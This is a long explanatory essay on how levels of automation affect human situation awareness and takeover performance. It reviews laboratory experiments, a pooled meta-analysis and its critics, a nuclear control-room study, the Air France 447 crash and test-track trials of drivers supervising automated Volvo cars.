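| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Better comprehension |

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also report that people recovered worse when the automation had removed them from carrying out the task. Comprehension was again the only level of awareness that differed significantly, but unlike in the navigation experiment, it was better under full automation than under manual control.

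Kaber and Endsley attribute this to workload. Students who had to monitor the screen, think up strategies and choose between them had little time to take in the boxes. When the computer chose the strategy, they could see which boxes mattered most and how far work on each had progressed.

This suggests that automation affects comprehension in two opposite ways, by freeing time to think about the situation and by removing the need to. Someone choosing a road already has plenty of time, so automation mostly takes away her reason to think. A student with too many boxes on the screen has reason to think but lacks the time, which automation can provide. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. A proper test would vary both the workload and the level of automation in the same task, to see whether automation improves comprehension when people are busy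 and harms it when they aren't.

The recovery results fit the theory less well. People in batch processing devised the strategies and chose the targets themselves, so they were hardly passive, but they recovered poorly, as did people in automated decision making. At both levels, targets could be queued in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the queue drew people's attention to future tasks, which made them slow to deal with the current failure. An operator who has queued her next six engagements could have the same trouble if the launcher stops after the second.

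So active involvement doesn't seem to be enough by itself. A person may have to be involved with what is happening now, and carrying out the task keeps them involved with it in a way that planning doesn't.

Automated decision making is the exception, because people at that level understood the situation relatively well but still recovered poorly. The researchers measured comprehension and recovery in separate runs, so the experiment can't show whether understanding the screen at the moment of failure helped a student take over faster.

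The experiment was also small. If the researchers spread the levels evenly over the students, each level had only 18 failures and 18 freezes, well short of Endsley's usual minimum of 30 answers per question. The same student also answered at all three freezes in a run. The lack of significant differences in perception and projection is weak evidence that the levels had similar effects on them.

Kaber's doctoral thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, added another possible remedy, alternating between automation and manual control during the task. He and Endsley pursued the idea in *The Effects of Level of Automation and Adaptive Automation on Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload* (2004), in which people also had to monitor a gauge. People performed the main task best at low levels of automation. Intermediate levels improved their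 awareness but not their performance. Automating the main task for longer stretches helped people monitor the gauge, presumably because they had attention to spare.

In these experiments, the best level of automation depends on whether a designer cares most about output, awareness or recovery, and on which part of the job the computer takes over.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley nevertheless draws a general conclusion from some thirty years of research, which she calls the "automation conundrum": as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its supervisors become less aware and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She repeats this conclusion in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), where "more automation" covers more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks.

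The target experiment doesn't fit such a general rule. Batch processing is only the third of ten levels, yet recovery from it was among the worst, and comprehension was better at the top of the scale than at the bottom. At most, the rule describes a tendency across many systems, with exceptions that depend on what the person is left to do. A later analysis that pooled 18 experiments tests that tendency more directly.

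Neither the navigation experiment nor the target experiment tested whether a more reliable machine makes its supervisor less aware. The case that it does comes mainly from research on complacency, which Kaber and Endsley say usually occurs with highly reliable automation.

Experiments may understate the effect. An operator who works 1,600 hours a year with a machine that fails once in 10,000 hours will see a failure about every six years. Experimenters cannot wait that long, so they make the machine fail during the session, and participants who expect something to go wrong are probably better prepared than the operator.

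Accidents are weaker evidence. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. The count is good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but it can't show that awareness falls as automation rises, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented and doesn't compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones.

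Endsley qualifies the claim about awareness. She writes that drivers using an autopilot may sometimes have better awareness than those driving by hand, because they are free to look around, and at other times worse awareness, because they have become complacent or disengaged. Their awareness becomes more variable, which may be harder to manage than a steady decline. They may not notice when their awareness is poor, for the same reason that self-ratings of awareness are unreliable.

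Even if the conundrum is true, more reliable automation needn't cause more accidents. The rate of uncaught failures is the machine's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the supervisor misses a failure. Suppose an old machine fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures. That gives one uncaught failure every 1,000 hours. A new machine fails once in 10,000 hours, but its supervisor has lost so much awareness that she misses 60% of the failures. She is six times as likely to miss a given failure, which is consistent with the conundrum, but she misses one only about every 16,700 hours.

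There is also a limit to how much worse a supervisor can get at catching failures. If she missed 10% of them on the old machine, she can at most miss all of them on the new one, a tenfold increase. A new machine that fails less than a tenth as often will therefore have fewer uncaught failures, even with nobody watching.

The calculation assumes that the machine does the same work as before and that an uncaught failure does the same damage. Both assumptions are probably wrong if people give the machine more to do because it is more reliable. For example, an air defence unit that trusts its new computer might use it in airspace crowded with airliners, where it would never have used the old one, and rely on the operator to catch the rare mistake. She would miss 60% of the failures there, and each failure could destroy an airliner.

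## Eighteen experiments and a nuclear control room: does more automation mean less awareness?

Full automation lowered people's comprehension in the navigation experiment and raised it in the target experiment. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments, including those two, to find the general tendency. They concluded that more automation lowers awareness, improves performance while the machine works, and worsens performance when it fails. Their evidence that awareness falls is thin, and an experiment with professional nuclear operators seems to contradict it.

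### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his co-authors call this trade-off between routine performance and failure performance the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works, and failure performance is how well the person does when it fails.

Reduced awareness is supposed to explain why people take over less well from more automated systems. When a machine does more of the job, its supervisor has attention to spare. If she spends it on other tasks, she loses track of what the machine is doing and has more to catch up on when it stops. But she may also take over badly because she is out of practice, as people in the navigation experiment may have been.

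### How the pooling worked

Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The team ranked manual work 0, the least automated condition 1, and so on. Ranks apply only within an experiment, so rank 2 in one could involve less automation than rank 1 in another. Within each experiment, the team could rank every pair of conditions using the definition of the degree of automation.

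The team then ranked the same conditions by their results and used Kendall's tau to compare the two rankings. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows an invented experiment with four consoles.

| Console | Degree of automation | Awareness questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 0 | 70% |
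| Computer labels tracks | 1 | 80% |
| Computer also recommends whether to fire | 2 | 60% |
| Computer also fires | 3 | 50% |

The four consoles can be compared in six pairs. Awareness rises with automation in one pair, from manual work to labels, and falls in the other five. Tau is the number of rises minus the number of falls, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (1 − 5)/6, or −.67.

The team treated two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. If the gap between 70% and 80% is not significant, the example has no rises, five falls and a tie. The usual correction for ties divides by the square root of 6 × 5 instead of by 6, which gives −5/5.48, or −.91. The relationship now looks stronger because the one result that went the other way counts as a tie. In other cases the same rule hides a real effect, because small experiments produce few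 significant differences and therefore many zeros.

Tau also doesn't measure the size of a difference. If awareness on the last console were 5% instead of 50%, tau would stay the same. The team accepted these drawbacks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, and excluding the rest would have left very little to pool.

### What the averages show

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Lowest and highest | Reported one-tailed p |
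|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | −.816 and 1 | < .001 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −.337 | −1 and .333 | .031 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −.242 | −1 and .913 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | −1 and .597 | .049 |

The benefit for routine performance is fairly secure, since 12 of the 16 experiments found it and only one found the opposite. The evidence on failure performance is weaker but still points in the predicted direction, with five of nine values negative. The workload result is less secure than it appears, because the reported test statistic, −1.284 for 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, not the reported .056.

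For awareness, the values are negative in five experiments, zero in four and positive in two. The value is −.837 for the navigation experiment and .597 for the target experiment. If there were no ties, an average of −.294 would mean that awareness was lower with more automation in about 65% of pairs and higher in 35%.

The p-value of .049 is just under the usual threshold of .05, and it comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect only a fall in awareness. That choice is questionable because the target experiment had already found a rise. A two-tailed test, which can detect a change in either direction, gives about .10. Even the one-tailed p is .0503 when recalculated from the eleven published values. Without the experiment that scored −1, which was still unpublished, the average shrinks to −.22 and the one-tailed p rises to about .10.

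What the team counted as awareness is also a problem. Some experiments used SAGAT or self-ratings. In others, the team inferred lost awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice or missing a problem because no alarm went off. This is the circular reasoning Flach warned about, and it makes the results on awareness and performance overlap. The team asks readers to treat the awareness finding with caution.

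### The step from analysing to choosing

The team's most striking result comes from six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also selected an action. For an air defence operator, this is the difference between a computer that labels a track "hostile" and one that tells her to fire. Across the six experiments, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance when the automation failed.

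The proposed explanation is the generation effect, in which people remember things better when they have produced them themselves. An operator who chooses her own actions would then understand the situation better when the automation stops. The team therefore advises designers who worry about operators having to take over to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. It rejects the simpler rule that medium levels of automation are best, because it found no level that brought benefits without drawbacks.

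However, only two of the six experiments have a value for failure performance, −.816 and −1. Manzey, Onnasch and Reichenbach ran both, so the −.90 comes from a single research group. The boundary doesn't seem to matter more for awareness either. Three of the six have a value for awareness (−.707, 0 and 0), and their average of −.24 is slightly weaker than the average for all eleven.

The target experiment doesn't fit the explanation well, because people in batch processing chose every target themselves and still recovered poorly. A machine that selects actions may well make takeovers harder, but little here shows that it does so by lowering awareness.

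### Students and professionals

In Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the complaint is about who took part.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, looked separately at the other four, which used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Three of those four have a value for awareness, and it is zero in each. The pooled fall in awareness therefore comes entirely from the eight student experiments that have a value, which average −.40.

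A zero in this scheme means only that nobody found a significant difference. One of the three experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, so they could have missed even a large effect. The third, by Metzger and Parasuraman, had 20 experienced air traffic controllers and a program that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the program than without it when it worked, and tended to do worse when it was unreliable. The latter difference wasn't significant (p = .14), so it was also counted as a zero.

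Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a task that a student learns in a few hours can't predict how a control-room crew will behave. This is plausible partly because laboratory automation usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. A professional who has used the same equipment for years may know that it performs poorly in certain weather or with certain tracks, and watch it more closely then. But long experience with a machine that rarely fails can also make people complacent, so expertise could either improve or reduce awareness.

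Even ranking the automation is difficult in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an attempt to check how a team of experts had ranked six nuclear scenarios from 1998. They counted how many automatic controllers, protections and programs were active, added up how long each one ran, and subtracted the manual work. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. Several airlines had a similar problem and gave up rigid levels of automation, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations don't fit a single order from low to high.

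### The nuclear experiment

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect using data from a 2002 experiment that had a different purpose. In a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant, eight licensed crews of three worked through a procedure by hand and with three increasing degrees of help from a computerized procedure system, which replaces a paper checklist. Simple versions keep the operator's place in the procedure, more advanced ones check whether the plant meets the conditions for the next step, and the most automated carry out steps themselves.

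Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system that took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which control the relief valves, and checked that the relief valves had closed. One relief valve stuck open, so the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step and the procedure system couldn't continue. The crew was supposed to close off the stuck valve with a separate block valve.

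Then a disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, activated the relief system again. With the valve stuck open, the plant would cool too fast and lose coolant unless the crew quickly closed the block valve. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the crew had to deal with the same valve once more.

More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well crews handled these events, or their workload, but their awareness rose with automation. The overall difference in awareness between the four conditions was borderline (p = .05), but a test for a steady upward trend gave a clearer result (p = .01).

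Jamieson and Skraaning give this result a tau of 1 in their version of the pooled table. That score is generous, because under the rules of the meta-analysis four conditions score 1 only if every pair differs significantly, which is unlikely when the overall test is borderline. Still, adding just two results, this one and a zero from an earlier procedure experiment of theirs, moves the pooled value for awareness from −.294 to −.17, with a one-tailed p of about .17.

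### Five objections

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment couldn't support such a strong conclusion. They raised five objections, some much stronger than others.

One objection to the experiment is that the valve failed, not the procedure system. A proper test would have made the system vanish or recommend a wrong step, because more automation could easily improve a crew's performance if it helps them manage faults and keeps working. This objection is partly right. The crews never faced bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught it. But the system did stop partway through the procedure and leave them with the problem. Real operators meet that kind of failure, so the result is still relevant.

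After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the ratings matched those of experts. This didn't measure awareness. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also think the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

The second half is weak, because the same operators worked in all four conditions and presumably knew the plant equally well in each. The first half is the best of the five objections. The questionnaire asked about past events after operators had seen how they turned out, and it didn't ask them to report the state of anything in the plant. A more automated procedure might simply have drawn their attention to the readings that mattered. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their answer to the critique,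 Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis had itself accepted very indirect signs of awareness. This is a fair point and weakens the evidence that awareness falls, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that it rises.

**Operators, however, reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.** The effect was clearly significant. They also thought they cooperated less well with the system. Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning play this down. The ratings do deserve more weight, if only because the operators were experts describing their own work. Yet self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness. The operators may have disliked an unfamiliar system. Or they may have noticed they were losing track and checked the plant more carefully, which would explain why their performance didn't suffer.

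Eight crews are too few to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. With that sample, a comparison between two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, so the original null results for performance were weak evidence of no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation raised the power to 94%. The effects were still nowhere near significant (p = .78 for response time and .70 for task performance). This largely answers the objection for large effects. But a power figure is hard to interpret without the effect size it assumes, and even a modest loss in performance when automation fails could matter a great deal in a reactor.

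**The experiment didn't measure routine performance**, so it can't test a trade-off between routine and failure performance. It can still test whether failure performance gets worse with more automation, which is the question that matters for safety. A more serious problem is that we can't tell whether the procedure system helped crews in normal work. If it gave them no real help, they may never have come to depend on it, and so would have lost nothing when it stopped. The earlier procedure experiment offers some reassurance, because its automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on failure performance or awareness. But its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and there seem to have been only about six of them.

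Another weakness, not among the five, is that a relief valve stuck open in every scenario, so after the first one a crew had good reason to expect trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning say that the crews didn't simply learn the block valve solution, and that some never found it. That rules out the worry that the task had become too easy to reveal differences, but crews could still have expected the later failures.

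The experiment is therefore weak evidence that automation raises awareness, but it does count against the idea that every increase in automation makes professionals worse at handling failures. Defenders of the lumberjack effect could reply that failure handling gets worse only at very high degrees of automation, which the team's original diagram allowed for. But then designers can make little use of the effect until someone establishes where the decline begins.

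### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the valve grew into a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define failure either so narrowly that they leave out most real accidents or so broadly that the term explains nothing. They propose three main types of failure. The examples in the table are invented.

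| Type | What goes wrong | Example in air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation itself breaks | The computer crashes and stops labelling tracks |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs as designed, but on bad data, outside the conditions it was built for or against another automatic system | A faulty height reading makes the computer label an airliner "hostile" |
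| Interaction breakdown | The operator can't see the automation's state, goals or limits | The console changes to automatic mode without a clear signal |

Slips and misunderstandings by people and organisations form a separate group. One of the real cases behind the scheme is the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009. A faulty altimeter reading led the autothrottle to cut the engines' power as if the aircraft were already landing. The pilots had good reason to regard the autothrottle as having failed, even though it wasn't itself broken.

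Researchers have rarely studied systemic failures. Kanaan and Donmez used the scheme to sort 93 failures from experiments on automated driving, and only two of the experiments involved systemic failures. The pooled results for failure performance are similarly limited because they cover only complete breakdowns after which people had to do the task by hand.

Other researchers wanted to classify automation failures differently. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, treats a failure as an event in a system of people and machines. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, classify failures using Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes whether the display shows a flight crew what the automation is doing,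 since a machine that performs as designed can still contribute to an accident.

The display matters a great deal for situation awareness. An operator whose computer crashes knows at once that she has to take over, even if she has lost track of the aircraft. If the computer labels an airliner "hostile" because of a wrong altitude reading, she gets no sign that she needs to step in, and will catch the error only if she already doubts the label. Lost awareness would presumably do more harm in the second case, but nobody has yet shown that people's responses differ in this way across types of failure.

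An experiment could test this by having licensed crews work with several degrees of automation. The procedure system would once, without warning, either stop or recommend a wrong step. In some runs, researchers would freeze the simulation just before the failure to measure what the crew knew at that point. Each crew could be surprised only once, so the experiment would need far more than eight crews.

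## Air France flight 447: when the autopilot hands back control

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic because the aircraft's speed readings no longer agreed. In Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme this was a systemic failure, since the autopilot worked as designed but on bad data. Two pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. In less than a minute they stalled the aircraft, which was otherwise in good order, and they never realised it had stalled. All 228 people on board died. The times and instrument readings come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority.

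### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris carried three pilots so they could take turns resting. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the copilot on the left had 6,547. At 2:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid storm clouds on the radar.

An aircraft measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and sense its pressure. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on flight 447. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flying pilot took over and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed.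 The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying the aircraft selected full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

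The table shows what the crew seem to have known at each step.

| Time | Event | Level 1: noticed | Level 2: understood | Level 3: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects | The disconnection alarm, but probably not the speed readings | Not why it had disconnected | No forecast on the recording |
| 2:10:16 | Nose is rising | Both pilots saw that something was wrong with the speeds | Neither connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed | Neither seems to have foreseen how much speed the climb would cost |
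| About 2:10:30 | Aircraft nears 37,000 feet | The colleague saw that they were climbing | He knew that they had to descend | He probably expected the correction to be enough |
| 2:10:51 | Continuous stall warning starts | Neither pilot mentioned the warning or the shaking | The flying pilot may have thought they were too fast | He may have expected full thrust to solve the problem |
| 2:11:42 | Captain returns | The copilots told him they had lost control | Nobody identified the stall | The flying pilot later forecast that they would reach 10,000 feet |

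BEA pieced this together from the voice and data recorders, so the entries for level 2 in particular are inferences made in hindsight.

The last row is an exception to the usual model, in which each level of situation awareness builds on the one before. The flying pilot could forecast the altitude correctly just by watching it drop. But he didn't know why the plane was falling, so the forecast didn't help him decide what to do.

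About 15 seconds after the continuous warning began, all three speed displays were working again and all showed 185 knots, about 90 knots slower than in cruise. The nose was 16 degrees up. For roughly half a minute, Billings's perfect observer could have worked out that the aircraft was stalling. But to do the same, the pilots would have had to trust displays that had failed a minute earlier, and look at them while struggling to keep the wings level.

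### The change of control law

On an A330, the pilot moves a side-stick and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces, using rules called control laws. In normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured speeds dropped sharply, the computers switched to a version of alternate law that lacks this protection, so a pull that would have been safe a few seconds earlier could now stall the aircraft. Yet the stick still raised and lowered the nose in much the same way as before.

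Mode awareness here meant noticing that the aircraft was in alternate law, understanding that it had lost its stall protection, and foreseeing what holding the stick back would do. The pilot not flying read out the change at 2:10:16, so he had at least noticed it. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have taken it in, and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft couldn't stall.

The displays gave the pilots little help. Whichever version of alternate law is active, its message reports that protections are lost, although some can remain. Other messages reported the loss of the autopilot and automatic thrust, but no message reported the cause, which was that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The pilot who was not flying spent several seconds reading the messages aloud in no particular order, which took his attention away from the climb.

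Alternate law also removed a physical cue. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull the stick back further as the aircraft slows towards a stall. In this version of alternate law, the A330 could slow down and stall without any further movement of the stick.

Pilots and researchers call it an automation surprise when a machine does something its operator didn't expect. The autopilot's disconnection was an obvious one, and a less obvious one came from the flight director, a pair of green bars on the main display that show the pilot how to steer. Before the failure, the bars guided the pilots to hold their altitude. They then vanished and came back several times. At 2:10:26 they returned in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and from 2:10:42 the target was 1,400. A label showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

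The BEA thinks the flying pilot probably tried to follow the flight director bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him at cruising altitude. The autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button, but the bars return by themselves once at least two sets of readings agree. The pilots could therefore have taken the bars' return as a sign that their guidance was sound again.

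### A warning that stopped as the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, and the sensors that measure this angle are unreliable at very low speeds. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers discard the angle readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which stops the warning.

Deep in the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the computer rejected the angle of attack readings it needed for the stall warning. The warning stopped within seconds of the captain's return, while the aircraft was still stalled. Whenever the pilot lowered the nose enough, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped again. To anyone who didn't know about the 60-knot limit, lowering the nose seemed to cause the stall and raising it to cure it. The pilots had no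 way of telling whether silence meant that the wing was flying normally or that the computer had no usable angle.

This reversal can't explain why the crew failed to act earlier. When it began, the stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the BEA doubts that the crew could still have recovered by then.

There are other possible reasons for that failure. In the first ten seconds after the disconnection, the stall warning had sounded twice, for about a second and then for less than half a second. It should have lasted longer, but the false low speeds had raised the angle needed to trigger it. Such short bursts are easy to dismiss. An altitude alert then sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The stall speed marker had also disappeared from the display, so the pilots had no visual confirmation of the warning. BEA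 cites research in which people under a heavy workload favoured what they saw over what they heard, and disregarded critical alarms.

The BEA compared statements from crews in 17 similar events, and many of them had also doubted the stall warning, which they considered inconsistent with their situation.

### Lost awareness, lost skill or misleading signals

People often fail to separate these explanations. An article in the magazine Flying, for instance, attributes the 2013 crash of an Asiana Boeing 777 in San Francisco to declining manual skill. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the American investigators' finding, which also includes the pilot's unintended deactivation of the automatic speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed, inadequate descriptions of the automation in the manuals, and fatigue. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

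The best evidence on flight 447 comes from other crews who met the same fault. BEA studied 13 cases in which A330s or A340s temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Four of the crews didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the records don't show any crew carrying out the procedure for it. Stall warnings went off in nine of the cases. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight. Most of the pilots held a normal cruising attitude or descended.

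So a crew could misunderstand the fault and survive it. BEA's simulation of flight 447 supports this. If the pilot had made no inputs after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. He would have needed to correct the roll, but he could have kept the aircraft safe for the first half-minute without knowing about the ice.

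This counts against the idea that lost awareness of the automation alone caused the crash, but the hours spent supervising the autopilot may still have contributed. The disconnection clearly surprised both men, who had been thinking about the storms and whether they could climb above them. A pilot can think hard about the weather without keeping in mind the pitch and thrust that the aircraft needs.

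Simulator studies also find that automation changes what pilots attend to. In a 1976 experiment by Spady that Gawron describes, seven pilots flew landing approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator. They spent 73% of their time looking at the flight director when flying by hand and 50% with the autopilot on, when they also looked at more instruments. In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots thought more about planning ahead and less about the task at hand. Their minds also wandered from the flight more often when everything was going to plan. An autopilot can give pilots time to understand the flight better, as it did for students in the target experiment, but they may not spend all of that time thinking about the flight.

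The argument that the flying pilot had lost manual skill rests on his first control inputs, which BEA calls abrupt and excessive. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the parts of a flight that airline pilots most often fly by hand. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling abilities.

The copilots may never have learned the necessary skills, however, rather than lost them. Neither had ever trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the aircraft is much closer to a stall than it is lower down. They had practised approaches to a stall at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. The BEA notes that full thrust and a nose-up attitude of about 12 degrees resemble the response they had learned for low altitude. That response would have made this stall worse, even if a pilot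 had applied it correctly.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This suggests that practising hand control isn't enough. But the pilots knew they were being tested, so the study is weak evidence of how pilots handle an aircraft in the first seconds after a shock.

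In 2003, an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM survived rough handling after ice affected at least two of its Pitot probes. Both pilots pushed and pulled violently on the controls, sometimes at the same time, which made the load on the aircraft range from almost twice normal gravity to slightly less than zero. Its altitude still varied by less than 600 feet, because the pilots answered the stall warnings by pushing the nose down.

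Shock and a lack of training in high-altitude flying are probably enough to explain why the pilot first pulled back on the stick. They don't explain as well why he kept pulling after his colleague had told him to descend. By then he probably misunderstood the aircraft's state, and the flight director display made that mistake more likely. Misleading signals best account for the last three minutes, when his attempts to lower the nose set off the stall warning instead of silencing it. Better situation awareness would have helped most in the middle period, between about 2:10:20 and 2:11:10, when he still had time to descend.

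### Gawron's 26 cases and the missing denominator

The 26 accidents Endsley cites for her automation conundrum probably come from Gawron's list, which also includes incidents without a crash. Flight 447 isn't on the list, but some of the cases resemble it. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with a faulty airspeed reading, possibly because of a blocked Pitot tube. The crew received an overspeed warning and then a stall warning, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. In 1992 an Air Inter A320 crashed near Strasbourg after the crew apparently selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. This was a problem of mode awareness, because the same digits mean different things in the two modes.

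A later defence of the lumberjack effect sorted Gawron's list into types of problem. It classed 15 cases (58%) as out-of-the-loop or awareness problems and seven (27%) as confusion about the automation, with some cases counted under more than one type. These figures aren't Gawron's, and they depend on a reading of descriptions that are often only a few lines long. Flach's objection applies wherever lost awareness was inferred from the crash itself.

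Even if every case were sorted correctly, Gawron's table couldn't show how often automation makes pilots lose awareness. It gives examples of human factors problems in the cockpit rather than a random sample of flights, and 24 of the 26 cases date from before 1997. It also leaves out every flight on which a crew lost track of the automation and landed safely.

Suppose that the list covered every accident in ten million flights, and that crews lost track of the situation on one flight in a hundred. The 15 accidents in which crews lost track would then come from 100,000 flights, or one in about 6,700. The other 11 would come from 9.9 million flights, or one in 900,000, so the accident rate would be about 135 times as high on flights where crews lost track. But the list would be the same if crews lost track on 58% of all flights, and the accident rate would then be the same whether they lost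 track or not.

Pilots' own reports have the opposite bias. Gawron cites a 1996 US Federal Aviation Administration review that named lack of mode awareness as a factor in only 6% of reports. The reviewers suspected the figure was low because people find it hard to report something they weren't aware of.

BEA's 13 cases come closer to giving a rate of lost control, because BEA selected them for the fault rather than for a crash. None of the 13 crews lost control. BEA left out the TAM flight because it had no crew report, so these cases aren't a random sample either. Even in a random sample, zero losses of control in 13 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in five.

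## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

On a Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) let an automated Volvo hit a stationary car or a bag of garbage. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car and step in when necessary, and most of those who crashed were looking at the road. Unlike the pilots of flight 447, the drivers had no alarms, and until the last few seconds the car drove as smoothly as it had for the previous half-hour.

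### Three experiments on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Each sat in the driver's seat while the car steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, a curve in the track let the driver see an object in the car's path, about 14 seconds before the car would reach it. The lead car then hid the object again, and swerved around it with about three seconds left, revealing it in full.

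| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A short request to supervise | None | The car braked by itself, and one driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | To watch the road | 5 hit the bag |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of training, which covered the car's failure to detect objects on the road | To watch the road and, for half the drivers, to hold the wheel | 16 hit the bag or an inflatable car |

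Without reminders, some drivers soon stopped watching the road. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the lead car swerved. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road but didn't prevent the crashes. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment were looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, as were about ten of the 16 who crashed in the third. Reminders to hold the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who got them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't.

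### Looking, noticing and understanding

Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that they needed to act. One was about to steer around the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. They gave these ratings after the event, so some drivers may have been justifying what they had done.

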